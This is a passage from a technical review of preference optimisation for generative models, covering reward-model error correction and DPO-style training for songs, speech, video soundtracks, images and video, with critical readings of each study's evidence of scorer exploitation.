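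The correction that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation, avoids this problem by considering only how training on an output would change that output's own score. It also leaves out the curvature of the scorer's loss, which is too expensive to compute for large models. For a scorer trained with squared error, this gives

$$\tilde r(x,y)\approx r(x,y)-\gamma\,\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

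Here $U$ is the true quality, $\phi$ is the scorer's weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an output has a score of 5 but a true quality of 2, the squared gradient is 4, and $\gamma=0.1$. The corrected reward is $5-0.1\times3\times4=3.8$, so the output ranks below one whose score and true quality are both 4.

True quality is unknown in practice, so a second version estimates the error from the last two versions of the scorer:

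$$r(x,y)-U(x,y)\;\propto\;-\big(r_{\text{new}}(x,y)-r_{\text{old}}(x,y)\big)$$

If retraining has just lowered an output's score, this version assumes that the score is still too high and lowers it further.

The first test used a small artificial problem in which each output was a list of ten numbers and quality peaked at one point. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard loop approached the peak and then drifted away, while the version with access to true quality reached it. Either of two simpler changes also largely prevented this collapse: using a larger scorer, or keeping all past judgements instead of only the latest 50. Keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. The benefit of keeping all judgements agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling works best. Together, the results suggest that collapse is mainly a risk for loops whose scorer is too small or trains only on recent data.

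The derivation also assumes that the scorer's loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction. Gauthier and colleagues checked this at 81 points during a run of the artificial problem and found it false at all of them. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one that included curvature.

The second test trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps using best-of-N fine-tuning, not DPO. At each step, the model generated eight responses to a prompt, and training increased the probability of the one with the highest corrected score. A frozen copy of the starting model provided the "true" preferences, based on the probability it assigned to each response. Another language model then compared answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness.

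| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences known, against the standard loop | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Error estimated from two scorers, against the standard loop | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is hard to interpret because the correction used the true preferences for all eight responses, while the standard loop used them only to retrain the scorer. These preferences also favoured responses with high probability under the starting model, so the correction may have worked partly like a KL penalty.

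The second comparison is fairer, but its margin is small. The reported one-sided $p$-value of 0.029 corresponds to about 0.06 in a two-sided test, and each method had only one training run. Gauthier and colleagues also did not compare the standard loop with the starting model, so the test doesn't show that a collapse had occurred.

A DPO loop could use the second version with little extra computation by scoring each new sample with both the current and previous reward models, then lowering the scores of samples that the current model rates below the previous one. Nobody has yet shown that this works better than training a sufficiently large reward model on all the judgements collected so far, which is the better-supported place to start.

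## Music, speech and sound for video

The song generator JAM went through three rounds of DPO with the same scorer, so nothing corrected the scorer's errors during training. JAM's developers also ran a listening test, so the scorer's ratings can be compared with people's.

### Songs

JAM is a flow-matching model with 530 million parameters that turns lyrics into songs of up to 3 minutes 50 seconds. The user sets the style with text or a recording, and gives the start and end time of every word. *JAM* (Liu, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports that after ordinary training on about a million English songs, the model's vocals sometimes sounded electronic and its songs could feel flat.

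Each round of DPO used the lyrics and styles of 13,000 to 20,000 training songs. The model generated five new songs from each song's lyrics and style, and each new song's score was the average of its five marks from the SongEval predictor. The highest- and lowest-scoring of the five songs became the preference pair. Three rounds required at least 195,000 songs. At three minutes each, that is nearly 10,000 hours of audio, far more than a panel of listeners could rate.

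Liu and colleagues tested every checkpoint on the lyrics of 250 songs released after JAM's training data. Audiobox-Aesthetics predicted the production quality and complexity scores in the table. The last column is a Fréchet distance between the generated and professionally produced songs.

| Checkpoint | SongEval musicality | Production quality | Production complexity | Words wrong | Distance from real music |
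|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.09 | 7.59 | 6.48 | 16.7% | 0.148 |
| Round 1 | 3.62 | 7.77 | 6.44 | 16.3% | 0.122 |
| Round 2 | 4.09 | 8.01 | 6.28 | 15.8% | 0.153 |
| Round 3 | 4.29 | 8.06 | 6.20 | 15.1% | 0.204 |
| Round 2, with anchor | 4.07 | 8.03 | 6.32 | 15.5% | 0.146 |
| Round 3, with anchor | 4.28 | 8.06 | 6.26 | 14.7% | 0.179 |

Musicality was part of the reward, so its rise shows only that the training worked as designed. Production quality and word errors also improved in every round, although neither was part of the reward. The distance from real music fell in the first round but then grew, ending 38% above its starting value. Liu and colleagues suggest that the later rounds may have introduced artefacts or moved the songs away from natural audio.

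The pattern resembles over-optimisation, but the distance does not measure quality directly. It would also grow if a generator wrote only excellent ballads, because the real songs used for comparison are varied. The steady fall in complexity suggests that the arrangements became simpler, which could also increase the distance.

The anchor is the standard flow-matching loss on real songs, with a weight of 0.2. Like TangoFlux's anchor, it can influence training despite its small weight beside a preference loss with $\beta=2{,}000$, because the gradients for winner and loser partly cancel while the anchor always pulls towards real songs. After three rounds, the anchor had removed a little under half of the increase in distance and lowered musicality by only 0.02. Liu and colleagues nevertheless used the third-round checkpoint without the anchor to compare JAM with other systems.

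One of those systems was LeVo, a song generator with 2.7 billion parameters. Eight listeners with formal musical training rated songs for ten lyrics on a scale of one to five, the same range as SongEval's scores.

| Aspect | SongEval: JAM | SongEval: LeVo | Listeners: JAM | Listeners: LeVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicality | 4.29 | 3.41 | 3.73 | 3.42 |
| Clear structure | 4.20 | 3.38 | 3.70 | 3.27 |
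| Natural vocals | 4.20 | 3.31 | 3.66 | 3.77 |

JAM leads in musicality by 0.88 on SongEval and by 0.31 in listener ratings. Its SongEval lead on natural vocals is 0.89, but listeners slightly preferred LeVo. They also rated LeVo's audio quality slightly higher, at 3.84 against 3.75. LeVo scores higher than JAM for production quality on Audiobox-Aesthetics, which was not used in JAM's training.

SongEval's mark for JAM's musicality was 0.56 higher than the listeners' mark. SongEval and the listeners gave LeVo almost the same mark, and they differed by less than 0.4 on each of the other three systems, so a difference in how listeners use the scale cannot easily explain the gap for JAM. The simplest explanation is that JAM learned to raise its SongEval marks in ways that people do not notice or value, although the two sets of marks come from different numbers of songs.

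The listening test is small. If the published spreads describe variation across the ten songs, the difference in musicality has a standard error of about 0.4, so even the lead of 0.31 could be due to chance. JAM did better on enjoyment, at 3.48 against 3.00.

The test also can't show how much DPO contributed, because nobody rated the pre-DPO version of JAM. Liu and colleagues credit both the preference training and JAM's control over word timing. In the main tests, JAM received the exact word timings of real songs. When GPT-4o guessed the timings within each sentence instead, the share of wrong words rose from 15% to 37% and SongEval musicality fell from 4.29 to 3.94.

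Before DPO, JAM with exact timings scored 3.09 on SongEval's musicality measure, below LeVo. Its later lead on this measure therefore came entirely from training on SongEval's own scores.

### Expert labels for songs

Other developers still pay experts to compare songs. StepAudio 3 Music, from the Chinese company StepFun, uses a language model to write a song as a sequence of music tokens and a flow-matching network to turn the tokens into sound. DPO updates only the language model.

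*StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single offline round. The team wrote roughly 500 prompts, made four versions of each with different captions and lyrics, and generated four songs per version. Music experts ranked each set of four songs, and the two with the largest difference in preference became a pair. This produced about 2,000 pairs from 8,000 songs. Listening to every song once would take about 400 hours if each lasted three minutes.

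| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SongBench musicality | 5.64 | 5.75 |
| Content enjoyment | 7.63 | 7.71 |
| Production quality | 8.27 | 8.39 |
| Match between music and caption | 0.416 | 0.447 |

The gains are small, but they are more trustworthy than gains on a metric that was also used to choose the training pairs. No automatic metric ranked these songs, so the generator could not directly learn a metric's errors. Feng and colleagues point out a weaker connection between SongBench and the training, because SongBench had helped select the data for an earlier stage.

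JAM's production quality rose four times as much over three rounds, from a lower starting point. That comparison can't show whether expert labels or a proxy works better, because the two systems differ in almost everything else. Feng and colleagues also didn't ask listeners to compare StepAudio before and after DPO. The finished model came fourth among the systems shown in blind public voting, but that result reflects the whole system rather than DPO alone.

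### Instrumental music

A round of preference optimisation may add little after other methods have already used the same scorer. For a competition entry that used the TuneJury reward model, Kim and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter generator to make ten-second instrumental clips. They used rewards at three stages.

In the first stage, the generator trained on about 535,000 real clips and received each clip's TuneJury score as an extra input. A user could then request a high-scoring clip by entering a high score. In the second stage, called expert iteration, Kim and colleagues generated about 630 clips and ranked them by their TuneJury and CLAP scores, weighted equally. They fine-tuned the generator on a mixture of real clips and the 64 best generated ones, then briefly on those 64 alone.

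The last stage was one pass of CRPO, TangoFlux's training method, on 2,000 pairs that CLAP alone had ranked. The table shows results for 100 prompts.

| Training so far | Distance from real music | CLAP score | TuneJury score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.600 | 0.230 | −0.392 |
| Score as an input | 0.468 | 0.262 | 0.028 |
| Expert iteration | 0.432 | 0.290 | 0.524 |
| Score input moved to another part of the network | 0.427 | 0.283 | 0.535 |
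| CRPO | 0.424 | 0.285 | 0.533 |

CRPO improved the CLAP score by 0.002 and the distance by 0.003. Regenerating the test clips from different random noise changed these measures by 0.015 and 0.013, so the effect of CRPO is too small to distinguish from chance. Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a statistical test on individual prompts.

One explanation is that expert iteration had already selected clips partly by CLAP score, leaving less room for CRPO to improve the model. The CRPO pass was also short, with a tenth as many pairs as one round of TangoFlux. TangoFlux, which had not trained on its own best samples beforehand, gained 0.022 in CLAP score from its first round. Kim and colleagues didn't test CRPO without expert iteration, so their result does not show which method is better.

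It is also unclear why expert iteration helped. The 64 selected clips made up only 0.06% of the training mixture, even after Kim and colleagues repeated them five times, so the improvement probably came from the final 5,000 steps on those clips alone, or simply from further training.

The same project shows how an error in a reward can affect a generator even without DPO. Kim and colleagues removed the vocals from all the training audio. In one run they computed TuneJury scores from the original recordings, and in another from the versions without vocals. With otherwise identical settings, the first run ended at a distance of 0.515 from real instrumental music and the second at 0.337.

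TuneJury's sensitivity to vocals, described earlier, led the generator to add vocal-like artefacts. Vocal removal leaves faint traces of singing, and these traces probably coincided with high scores in the training data. Asking the generator for a high score would then reproduce them.

This failure arose while the generator was learning from real clips labelled with scores, not from winners chosen among its own samples, so the artefacts could not build up over rounds as they could in a preference loop. Scoring the instrumental versions reduced the problem but did not remove it, and the final system still ran every generated clip through vocal-removal software three times.

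### Speech

Speech has an obvious automatic reward, because a recogniser can check whether the generator said the right words. Shin and colleagues tried it on the Korean call-centre model that they also trained with DPO. They used GRPO with a reward based on $c$, the recogniser's character error rate, and $\ell$, the average negative log-probability per generated token:

$$U_c=1-\tanh(\tau_c c),\qquad U_\ell=e^{-\ell/\tau_\ell},\qquad R=\frac{1}{0.6/U_c+0.4/U_\ell}$$

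The constants $\tau_c$ and $\tau_\ell$ set how quickly each score falls as its error grows. If $U_c=0.1$ and $U_\ell=1$, the reward is 0.16, whereas a weighted average would give 0.46. A good result on one measure therefore can't make up for a very bad one on the other.

GRPO reduced character errors from 2.9% to 2.2%, the lowest rate of any system in the test. But listeners also gave it the lowest Elo score, 754 against 1150 for the starting model, which corresponds to losing about nine in ten comparisons between the two. Its pitch varied less than before, making the speech nearly monotone.

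The reward doesn't measure intonation, and its second term may even discourage expressive intonation, because a flat delivery is often more predictable. When Shin and colleagues added a reward for similarity to the target speaker's voice, similarity rose, but the model often failed to stop generating speech, and the character error rate reached 42.6%.

DPO on human-labelled pairs did much better with listeners than GRPO, scoring between 1064 and 1190. Only the second DPO round beat the starting model, and that lead could be due to chance. The first round began from the starting model, which GRPO had not damaged, although Shin and colleagues describe DPO as restoring natural intonation. The starting model had already beaten the three commercial systems in the test, the best of which scored 1047.

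The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a reward that ignores intonation, but much weaker evidence that repeated DPO improves a model that already sounds natural. Shin and colleagues blame the reward rather than GRPO itself, which seems right. A DPO loop that ranked samples by recognition error would also ignore intonation, though they did not test one.

Other speech developers rank samples by several measures and keep training short. Voxtral TTS, from the French company Mistral, imitates a voice from as little as three seconds of speech. Its language model predicts one token for each short frame of audio, which mainly represents what the speaker says. A flow-matching network then predicts 36 numbers that describe how the frame sounds.

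*Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) adds a standard DPO loss for the tokens to a flow-matching DPO loss for the sound, adapted from MR-FlowDPO. It sets $\beta$ to 0.1 for the token loss and 0.5 for the flow-matching loss. The latter is much smaller than the 2,000 used in TangoFlux and JAM, but Voxtral's loss sums the errors over all frames. A ten-second clip has 125 frames of 36 numbers each, so 0.5 on the sum is equivalent to 2,250 on the average. If TangoFlux and JAM average their errors, the settings are about equally strong.

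Before DPO, the model generated several samples for each text and voice. The developers chose winners and losers by word errors, similarity to the voice, steadiness of volume, predicted quality and the judgements of language models. They also kept the original training loss on high-quality speech as an anchor. They stopped training after one pass through the pairs because longer training on synthetic speech made the voice more robotic. By the definitions used here, this is a single round of offline training.

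| Language | Word errors before DPO | After | Predicted quality before DPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.08% | 0.83% | 3.05 | 3.12 |
| French | 5.01% | 3.22% | 2.76 | 2.83 |
| English | 0.84% | 0.63% | 4.25 | 4.30 |
| Hindi | 3.39% | 4.99% | 3.43 | 3.56 |

The speech recogniser made fewer word errors in eight of the nine languages and more in Hindi. Predicted quality rose in all nine, most in Hindi. The quality predictor, UTMOS-v2, was also one of the measures used to choose the pairs, and *Voxtral TTS* reports that UTMOS-v2 scores correlate only weakly with human preferences. Similarity to the target voice barely changed, although improving it was one of the aims.

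The developers say Voxtral skips fewer words and fades in volume less often after DPO. A recogniser or a loudness measure can detect these large, audible faults, so a proxy should work well for them. Native speakers preferred Voxtral to a commercial system in 68.4% of voice-cloning comparisons, but they did not compare Voxtral before and after DPO.

Using better speech as the winner seems a natural way to avoid the limits of the generator's own samples. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this on two speech generators, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS. The loser in each pair was the generator's own speech, and the winner was either a real recording or speech from Qwen3-TTS, a stronger generator. The table shows word error rates on the LibriTTS and SEED test sets.

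| Training | CosyVoice: LibriTTS | CosyVoice: SEED | GPT-SoVITS: LibriTTS | GPT-SoVITS: SEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87% | 4.27% | 9.50% | 4.27% |
| DPO, real recordings as winners | 4.59% | 6.33% | 18.12% | 5.25% |
| DPO, Qwen3-TTS speech as winners | 3.27% | 2.60% | 7.54% | 4.46% |

Using real recordings as winners made the generated speech less intelligible in all four tests, while using synthetic speech made it more intelligible in three. This may be partly because a generator can learn only from what its own tokens can represent. When Vu and colleagues converted the winners into CosyVoice's tokens and back into sound, the real recordings lost most of their intelligibility advantage, but the Qwen3-TTS speech kept its advantage. They also cite earlier speech studies in which ranking a model's own outputs helped more than using real recordings as winners.

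Training statistics did not predict which winners would help. CosyVoice's average log-probability per token for the winning speech fell by 0.35 with real recordings and by 0.32 with synthetic speech, yet intelligibility worsened with the real recordings and improved with the synthetic speech. Two losses that treat winner and loser separately instead of comparing them avoided most of the damage from real recordings. DPO was also sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raised CosyVoice's word error rate on LibriTTS from 4.59% to 29.78%.

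Fresh samples may not always help. In the first stage of another experiment, each winner began with Qwen3-TTS speech and CosyVoice completed it. The second stage used complete Qwen3-TTS recordings as winners and new samples from the partly trained CosyVoice as losers. With DPO, the word error rate rose by 1.04 percentage points from the first stage to the second (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.50).

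Vu and colleagues suggest that treating the improved model's samples as losers may have discouraged what it had just learned. The second stage also changed the winners and reset the optimiser, so they could not isolate the cause. The usual loop should be less prone to this problem because the newest checkpoint produces both the winners and the losers, so training favours some of the model's current behaviour instead of rejecting all of it.

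All these measurements are automatic, and they often gave conflicting results. With synthetic winners, CosyVoice made fewer word errors and its predicted quality improved, but its similarity to the target voice fell from 0.731 to 0.712.

### Sound for video

Sound for a silent video has to suit the scene, match any description, sound good and start at the right moment. HarmoniDPO, which Peng and Zhang built on Tango 2, ranks its samples with a reward that adds three scores:

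- **Match to the video:** similarity according to CAV-MAE, a model trained on video and sound together.
- **Match to the text:** the CLAP score.
- **Sound quality:** the Audiobox-Aesthetics prediction.

Peng and Zhang put the three scores on a common scale and weight them equally. Unlike MR-FlowDPO, they do not require the winner to lead on every score.

Peng and Zhang drew 4,500 videos from VGGSound, a public collection of short clips. In the main version, the current model generates eight soundtracks per video, and the best and worst become a pair. To make the samples differ more, they vary the number of generation steps and the guidance strength. Winners may then come disproportionately from the better settings, so the model could partly be learning to produce at ordinary settings what it could already produce at better ones.

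The reference model changes at the end of every epoch. The loss also takes account of how far apart the two rewards are:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big]-\lambda\,\big[R(y_w)-R(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

When the generator equals the reference, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, this loss gives a weight of 0.88 to a pair whose rewards differ by 2, and 0.55 to a pair whose rewards differ by 0.2. Training also has to separate the first pair further before its weight falls. Weighting pairs this way makes sense if a large difference in reward means a large difference in quality, but if an artefact causes the difference, the loss puts extra weight on the mistake. Like ordinary DPO, the loss has no finite minimum.

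Peng and Zhang's tests vary the number of samples and the way the model represents video. The number of samples had a clear effect. The tests don't vary the loss or the schedule for replacing the reference, so how much either contributes is unknown. The video match scores in the next table come from a model that was not part of the reward.

| Soundtracks per video | CLAP score | Video match | Fréchet distance |
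|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 28.35 | 12.54 | 7.72 |
| 2 | 29.35 | 12.33 | 8.34 |
| 4 | 30.54 | 12.95 | 7.76 |
| 8 | 31.75 | 13.27 | 6.54 |
| 12 | 32.15 | 13.15 | 6.67 |

With two samples, the CLAP score was higher than without preference training, but the other two measures were worse. With eight, all three were better. Going from eight to twelve raised only the CLAP score, which is part of the reward. Peng and Zhang suggest that with twelve samples, the clips may match the description better but have subtle flaws in the sound. The changes are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if the model were exploiting CLAP.

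Eight members of the researchers' laboratory also rated soundtracks from one to five. The version with eight samples scored highest, averaging 3.92 for quality and 3.95 for relevance to the video. Each person gave four ratings per version, so each average is based on only 32 ratings.

Peng and Zhang say that preference training improved synchronisation, citing CLAP and video-match scores. Those scores measure whether a clip contains the right kind of sound, but a bark can match a video of a dog and still come half a second late. In a separate test of when sounds begin, the finished HarmoniDPO system reached 32.5% accuracy, compared with 28.5% for the best earlier system. The test did not include HarmoniDPO before preference training, so the advantage may come from how the model processes video.

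A comparison of two soundtracks for a video of a stream raises a similar doubt. Preference training weakened the highest and lowest frequencies and concentrated the sound in the middle range, which Peng and Zhang describe as less noisy and more natural. But running water is a broad mixture of frequencies, so the quieter soundtrack may be more pleasant without being more accurate. Checking its accuracy would require a comparison with the real stream.

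## Images, video and other outputs

Some kinds of reward hacking are easy to spot early in an image loop, because a developer can look over sixteen images in a few seconds. Listening to five versions of a three-minute song takes fifteen minutes. Video is harder to check than images because a still frame doesn't show motion. Video also takes far longer to generate. *Golden Anchor for Video Generation* reports that HunyuanVideo-1.5 needs about five minutes on an RTX 4090 graphics card to generate a five-second clip. At that speed, the 100,000 samples in one TangoFlux round would take more than 8,000 hours on a single card.

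### Image scorers and their visible biases

Developers of image generators can choose from several ready-made scorers. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists an aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. The aesthetic predictor scores the image alone, while the other three also take the prompt into account.

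Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Image as Its Own Reward* that PickScore and the HPS models favour oversaturated colours. They asked people to compare Stable Diffusion 3 before and after reinforcement learning with PickScore as the reward. The trained model's images were more attractive but lower in quality. With a reward for legible text, the images matched their prompts better but were less attractive.

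Mao and colleagues also suggest a simple check for whether a generator is exploiting its scorer. They generated reference images with a stronger model, Qwen-Image, and found that existing scorers gave many good reference images low marks. If the generator's average score rises above that of the references, they assume it is exploiting the scorer and retrain the scorer to tell the two sets of images apart. A preference loop could use the same check with little extra work, although a generator that surpassed its references would also trigger it. The retraining is riskier, because the scorer may learn to reward Qwen-Image's style instead of better images.

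### PRDP: online and offline training compared

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, made an early comparison of online and offline training for images. Their method trains on pairs of images for the same prompt, but it uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. For images $a$ and $b$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(h_\theta(a)-h_\theta(b)-\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the generator's probability to the reference model's probability for the whole path from noise to image. PRDP stores every intermediate image along the path, so it can calculate the log-ratio as a sum over steps. If the rewards of the two images in a pair differ by $2\beta$, the loss is lowest when their log-ratios differ by 2. PRDP therefore has a finite target for the difference in log-ratios of each pair, unlike DPO with a fixed ranking.

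The comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 45 prompts of the form "A painting of a squirrel". The online version generated 512 new images in each of 100 short rounds. The offline version generated all 51,200 images with the starting model, then made the same number of weight updates. Online training matched the offline version's final reward after about ten rounds and kept improving. The result was similar with HPSv2 and with PickScore.

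This test isolates the effect of fresh samples better than TangoFlux's does, because both versions used the same numbers of images and updates. But each run was evaluated only on the reward it was trained on, so the test shows that fresh samples help a generator raise its proxy reward, not that they produce better images.

Deng and colleagues then trained on more than 100,000 prompts. The average HPSv2 score rose from 0.269 to 0.318 on those prompts and from 0.267 to 0.305 on new prompts from another dataset. Most of the gain carried over to the new prompts, so overfitting to the training prompts can't explain it, but the model could have learned to exploit the scorer.

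DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method, worked on 45 prompts but failed on the large set, where its score fell to 0.246. It compares each image's reward with the average for that prompt, and each prompt appeared only about five times, too few to estimate an average. Comparing two images for the same prompt avoids this problem because any effect of the prompt's difficulty cancels out.

Another experiment used the aesthetic predictor as the only reward. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, began to produce similar images for every animal, regardless of the prompt. PRDP did the same with a weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.1$). With $\beta=10$, it raised the aesthetic score while its images still matched their prompts, as measured by HPSv2 and PickScore, which were not part of the reward.

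The 45-prompt runs with HPSv2 and PickScore used a much smaller $\beta$ of 0.00003. The wider range of aesthetic scores probably explains only a small part of the difference, so these runs had almost no KL penalty. Deng and colleagues say the resulting images have more vivid colours and details. This may be a real improvement or the start of the oversaturation that Mao and colleagues describe, and there were no human ratings to show which.

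### Labels for half-finished images

Some methods apply the ranking of two finished images to every step that led to them. In D3PO, if image A beats image B, every half-noisy version of A counts as better than the corresponding version of B. Ren and colleagues show that this is sometimes wrong. A half-noisy image can still develop into many different pictures, so its quality is the average reward of those pictures, and the picture the model happened to finish may be unusually good or bad.

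TailorPO generates two possible next steps from the same partly denoised image. It estimates the reward of each, trains on the pair and continues from the better one. The preference label then reflects a difference that arose at that step, but the method has to score images throughout generation instead of once at the end.

Ren and colleagues also argue that D3PO can push the generator towards the loser. When the network responds similarly to the two half-noisy images, the update follows the direction

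$$(x^w_{t-1}-x^l_{t-1})+(\mu^l-\mu^w)$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the next, slightly cleaner image and $\mu$ is the centre of the distribution it came from. The second bracket does point from winner to loser. However, each new image is its centre plus random noise, so the whole expression equals the winner's noise minus the loser's. The second bracket only removes the difference that already existed before the step, which seems right. Wrong labels for individual steps look like the more serious problem.

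### Online DPO for an image generator with web search

*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses online DPO in a system for prompts that require specific knowledge, such as what the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo looks like. An 8-billion-parameter vision-language model decides whether to search the web, chooses reference images and rewrites the prompt. An image generator then draws the picture.

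During training, the generator produces five images per prompt. A vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores them on up to nine aspects, including accuracy, legible text and physical plausibility. The best and worst images form a pair, with a penalty that discourages pairing nearly identical images, because training on very similar pairs can make the generator fit the better image worse.

Training FLUX.2 Klein, a 4-billion-parameter generator, used about 7,000 pairs and took 24 hours on eight H20 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. The judge ran on another GPU. Training drew new samples after every two weight updates, so it was almost fully online.

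The reference model is a running average that moves 1% of the way towards the newest weights every four updates. If each batch of 64 prompts gave 64 pairs, the run had about 220 updates, and the starting weights still made up more than half of the average at the end. The reference probably behaved more like a fixed one than like TangoFlux's, which changes completely after each round.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 651 prompts that require outside knowledge and 100 that do not. A different model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored the results out of 100. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 on a sample of 500 images. The table covers FLUX.2 Klein and a second generator, Bagel.

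| Generator | Knowledge prompts: before DPO | After | Other prompts: before DPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein, with search | 26.4 | 29.2 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, without search | 24.1 | 25.0 | 51.0 | 49.9 |
| Bagel, with search | 23.4 | 24.7 | 52.6 | 52.4 |
| Bagel, without search | 21.5 | 22.4 | 49.3 | 48.8 |

DPO improved results on knowledge prompts and slightly lowered them on other prompts. Wang and colleagues say that it moved knowledge into the generator's weights, so that fewer prompts need a search. However, FLUX.2 Klein gained 2.8 points with search and only 0.9 without, so most of the improvement probably came from using the references better. The generator also had little chance to learn facts in training that would recur in the test, because 93% of the people, characters and objects in the dataset appeared in only one prompt.

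Retraining the search model to suit the improved generator raised FLUX.2 Klein's score by another 2.6 points to 31.8, compared with 71.0 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The experiment shows that an online loop with a large judge is feasible for images, but it is unclear how much the fresh samples helped, because Wang and colleagues report neither an offline comparison nor results at different stages of DPO.

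### A reward model for video

A reward model for video must score motion as well as appearance. Liu and colleagues built one, VideoReward, for the text-to-video experiment described earlier, which compared a constant $\beta$ with one that varied by noise level. They generated 108,000 videos with 12 models and formed 182,000 pairs, each with videos from two different models. Annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion quality and match to the text, and could declare a tie.

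VideoReward uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta\,e^{r_B}}$$

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the chance that B wins, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. At $\theta=5$, the value Liu and colleagues chose, two videos with equal scores tie 67% of the time. If A's score is 3 higher than B's, A wins 80% of the time and ties 19%. In tests, this version gave tied pairs similar scores, while the ordinary model often gave them very different ones.

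The network also calculates visual and motion quality before it processes the prompt, so that a video's visual quality score doesn't change with the prompt it is paired with.

VideoReward agreed with annotators on 73.6% of pairs from modern video models, excluding ties. VideoScore, an older scorer, agreed on 50.2%, no better than guessing, although it had reached 71.7% on two-second clips from earlier models. Like the music scorers, it became unreliable as generators changed. Online optimisation requires comparing videos from the same generator, and VideoReward's accuracy on such pairs is unknown.

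Liu and colleagues used these scores for offline training. They relabelled the existing videos from the 12 models with VideoReward, then trained a separate 1-billion-parameter model on the resulting fixed set of pairs using Flow-DPO, the flow-matching loss.

Fine-tuning on the winning videos alone did worse than Flow-DPO with a constant $\beta$. VideoReward scored the fine-tuned model's videos as matching the text better than the starting model's in only 46% of comparisons, against 68% for Flow-DPO. VideoReward also labelled the training pairs, so these figures mainly show how well each method learned its preferences. The total VBench score fell to 82.3 with fine-tuning and barely changed with Flow-DPO. Liu and colleagues report that human comparisons also favoured the Flow-DPO model.

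Rewards can also guide generation without changing the generator's weights. At each generation step, one such method nudges the partly denoised video in the direction that raises its score. When the score covered only visual and motion quality, the guided videos beat unguided ones on visual quality in 86% of comparisons and on motion quality in 93%, but on match to the text in only 27%. As in PRDP's experiment with the aesthetic predictor, a reward that left out the prompt made the output follow the prompt less closely.

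Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores after people see a marked fall in quality. They attribute this to the reward being differentiable, which lets an optimiser follow its gradient towards errors. That explanation applies to the nudging method, but a DPO loop could reach the same errors by sampling and ranking, without using that gradient.

OnlineVPO, a 2024 method cited by Liu and colleagues, refreshes the preference pairs during video training, using online DPO to avoid training on outdated samples. Liu and colleagues did not test whether this would have helped in their own experiment.

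### Ranking images by the videos they produce

Many video systems first generate an image and then animate it. *Golden Anchor* trains only the image generator, Z-Image-Turbo, and ranks its images by the videos made from them.

The starting generator made four images for each of 12,354 prompts, which took about 21 GPU-hours. HunyuanVideo-1.5 then animated all 49,416 images, which took about 4,100 GPU-hours. VideoReward scored the videos, and the 52,084 image pairs whose video scores differed by at least 0.05 went into the training set. Training used a single offline round of the generator's own samples because rendering videos for a second round of the same size would take about another 4,100 GPU-hours.

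Each image was animated only once, so some labels reflect luck in the animation. The minimum gap removed the closest 30% of pairs, but animating a few hundred images a second time would show how often the remaining rankings reverse.

Image scores predicted video quality poorly, although scoring the images directly would have taken far less computation. Ratings of an image's aesthetics and quality correlated with VideoReward's scores at no more than 0.12 in absolute value, and images with more structure and texture tended to produce worse videos. A generator trained on image scores made sharper images, but VideoReward rated its videos below those of the untrained generator with all four models used to animate the images.

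The next table shows how many test clips contained substantial motion, calculated from the published percentages. Only HunyuanVideo-1.5 had supplied training labels.

| Animating model | Clips | Untrained | Trained on image scores | Trained on video scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 216 | 178 | 171 | 188 |
| LTX-Video | 216 | 119 | 114 | 138 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 216 | 156 | 163 | 167 |
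| Kling v3 Pro | 50 | 34 | 45 | 47 |

Training on video scores increased motion with every model, including the three not used in training. The gains with HunyuanVideo-1.5 and CogVideoX-1.5 are only 10 and 11 clips out of 216, and those 216 come from 72 images animated three times each, so either gain could be due to chance. The increase with Kling is too large to be chance, but training on image scores produced nearly the same increase. VideoReward's scores also rose with all four models, but these and the motion measurements are all automatic.

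Z-Image-Turbo generates images in only a few steps, an ability that ordinary fine-tuning can damage. To protect it, the developers attached an extra set of frozen weights during training and removed them afterwards. When the generator was trained without these weights, the VideoReward score with HunyuanVideo-1.5 rose by 0.29 instead of 0.14, but the number of clips with substantial motion fell to 174, below the untrained generator's 178.
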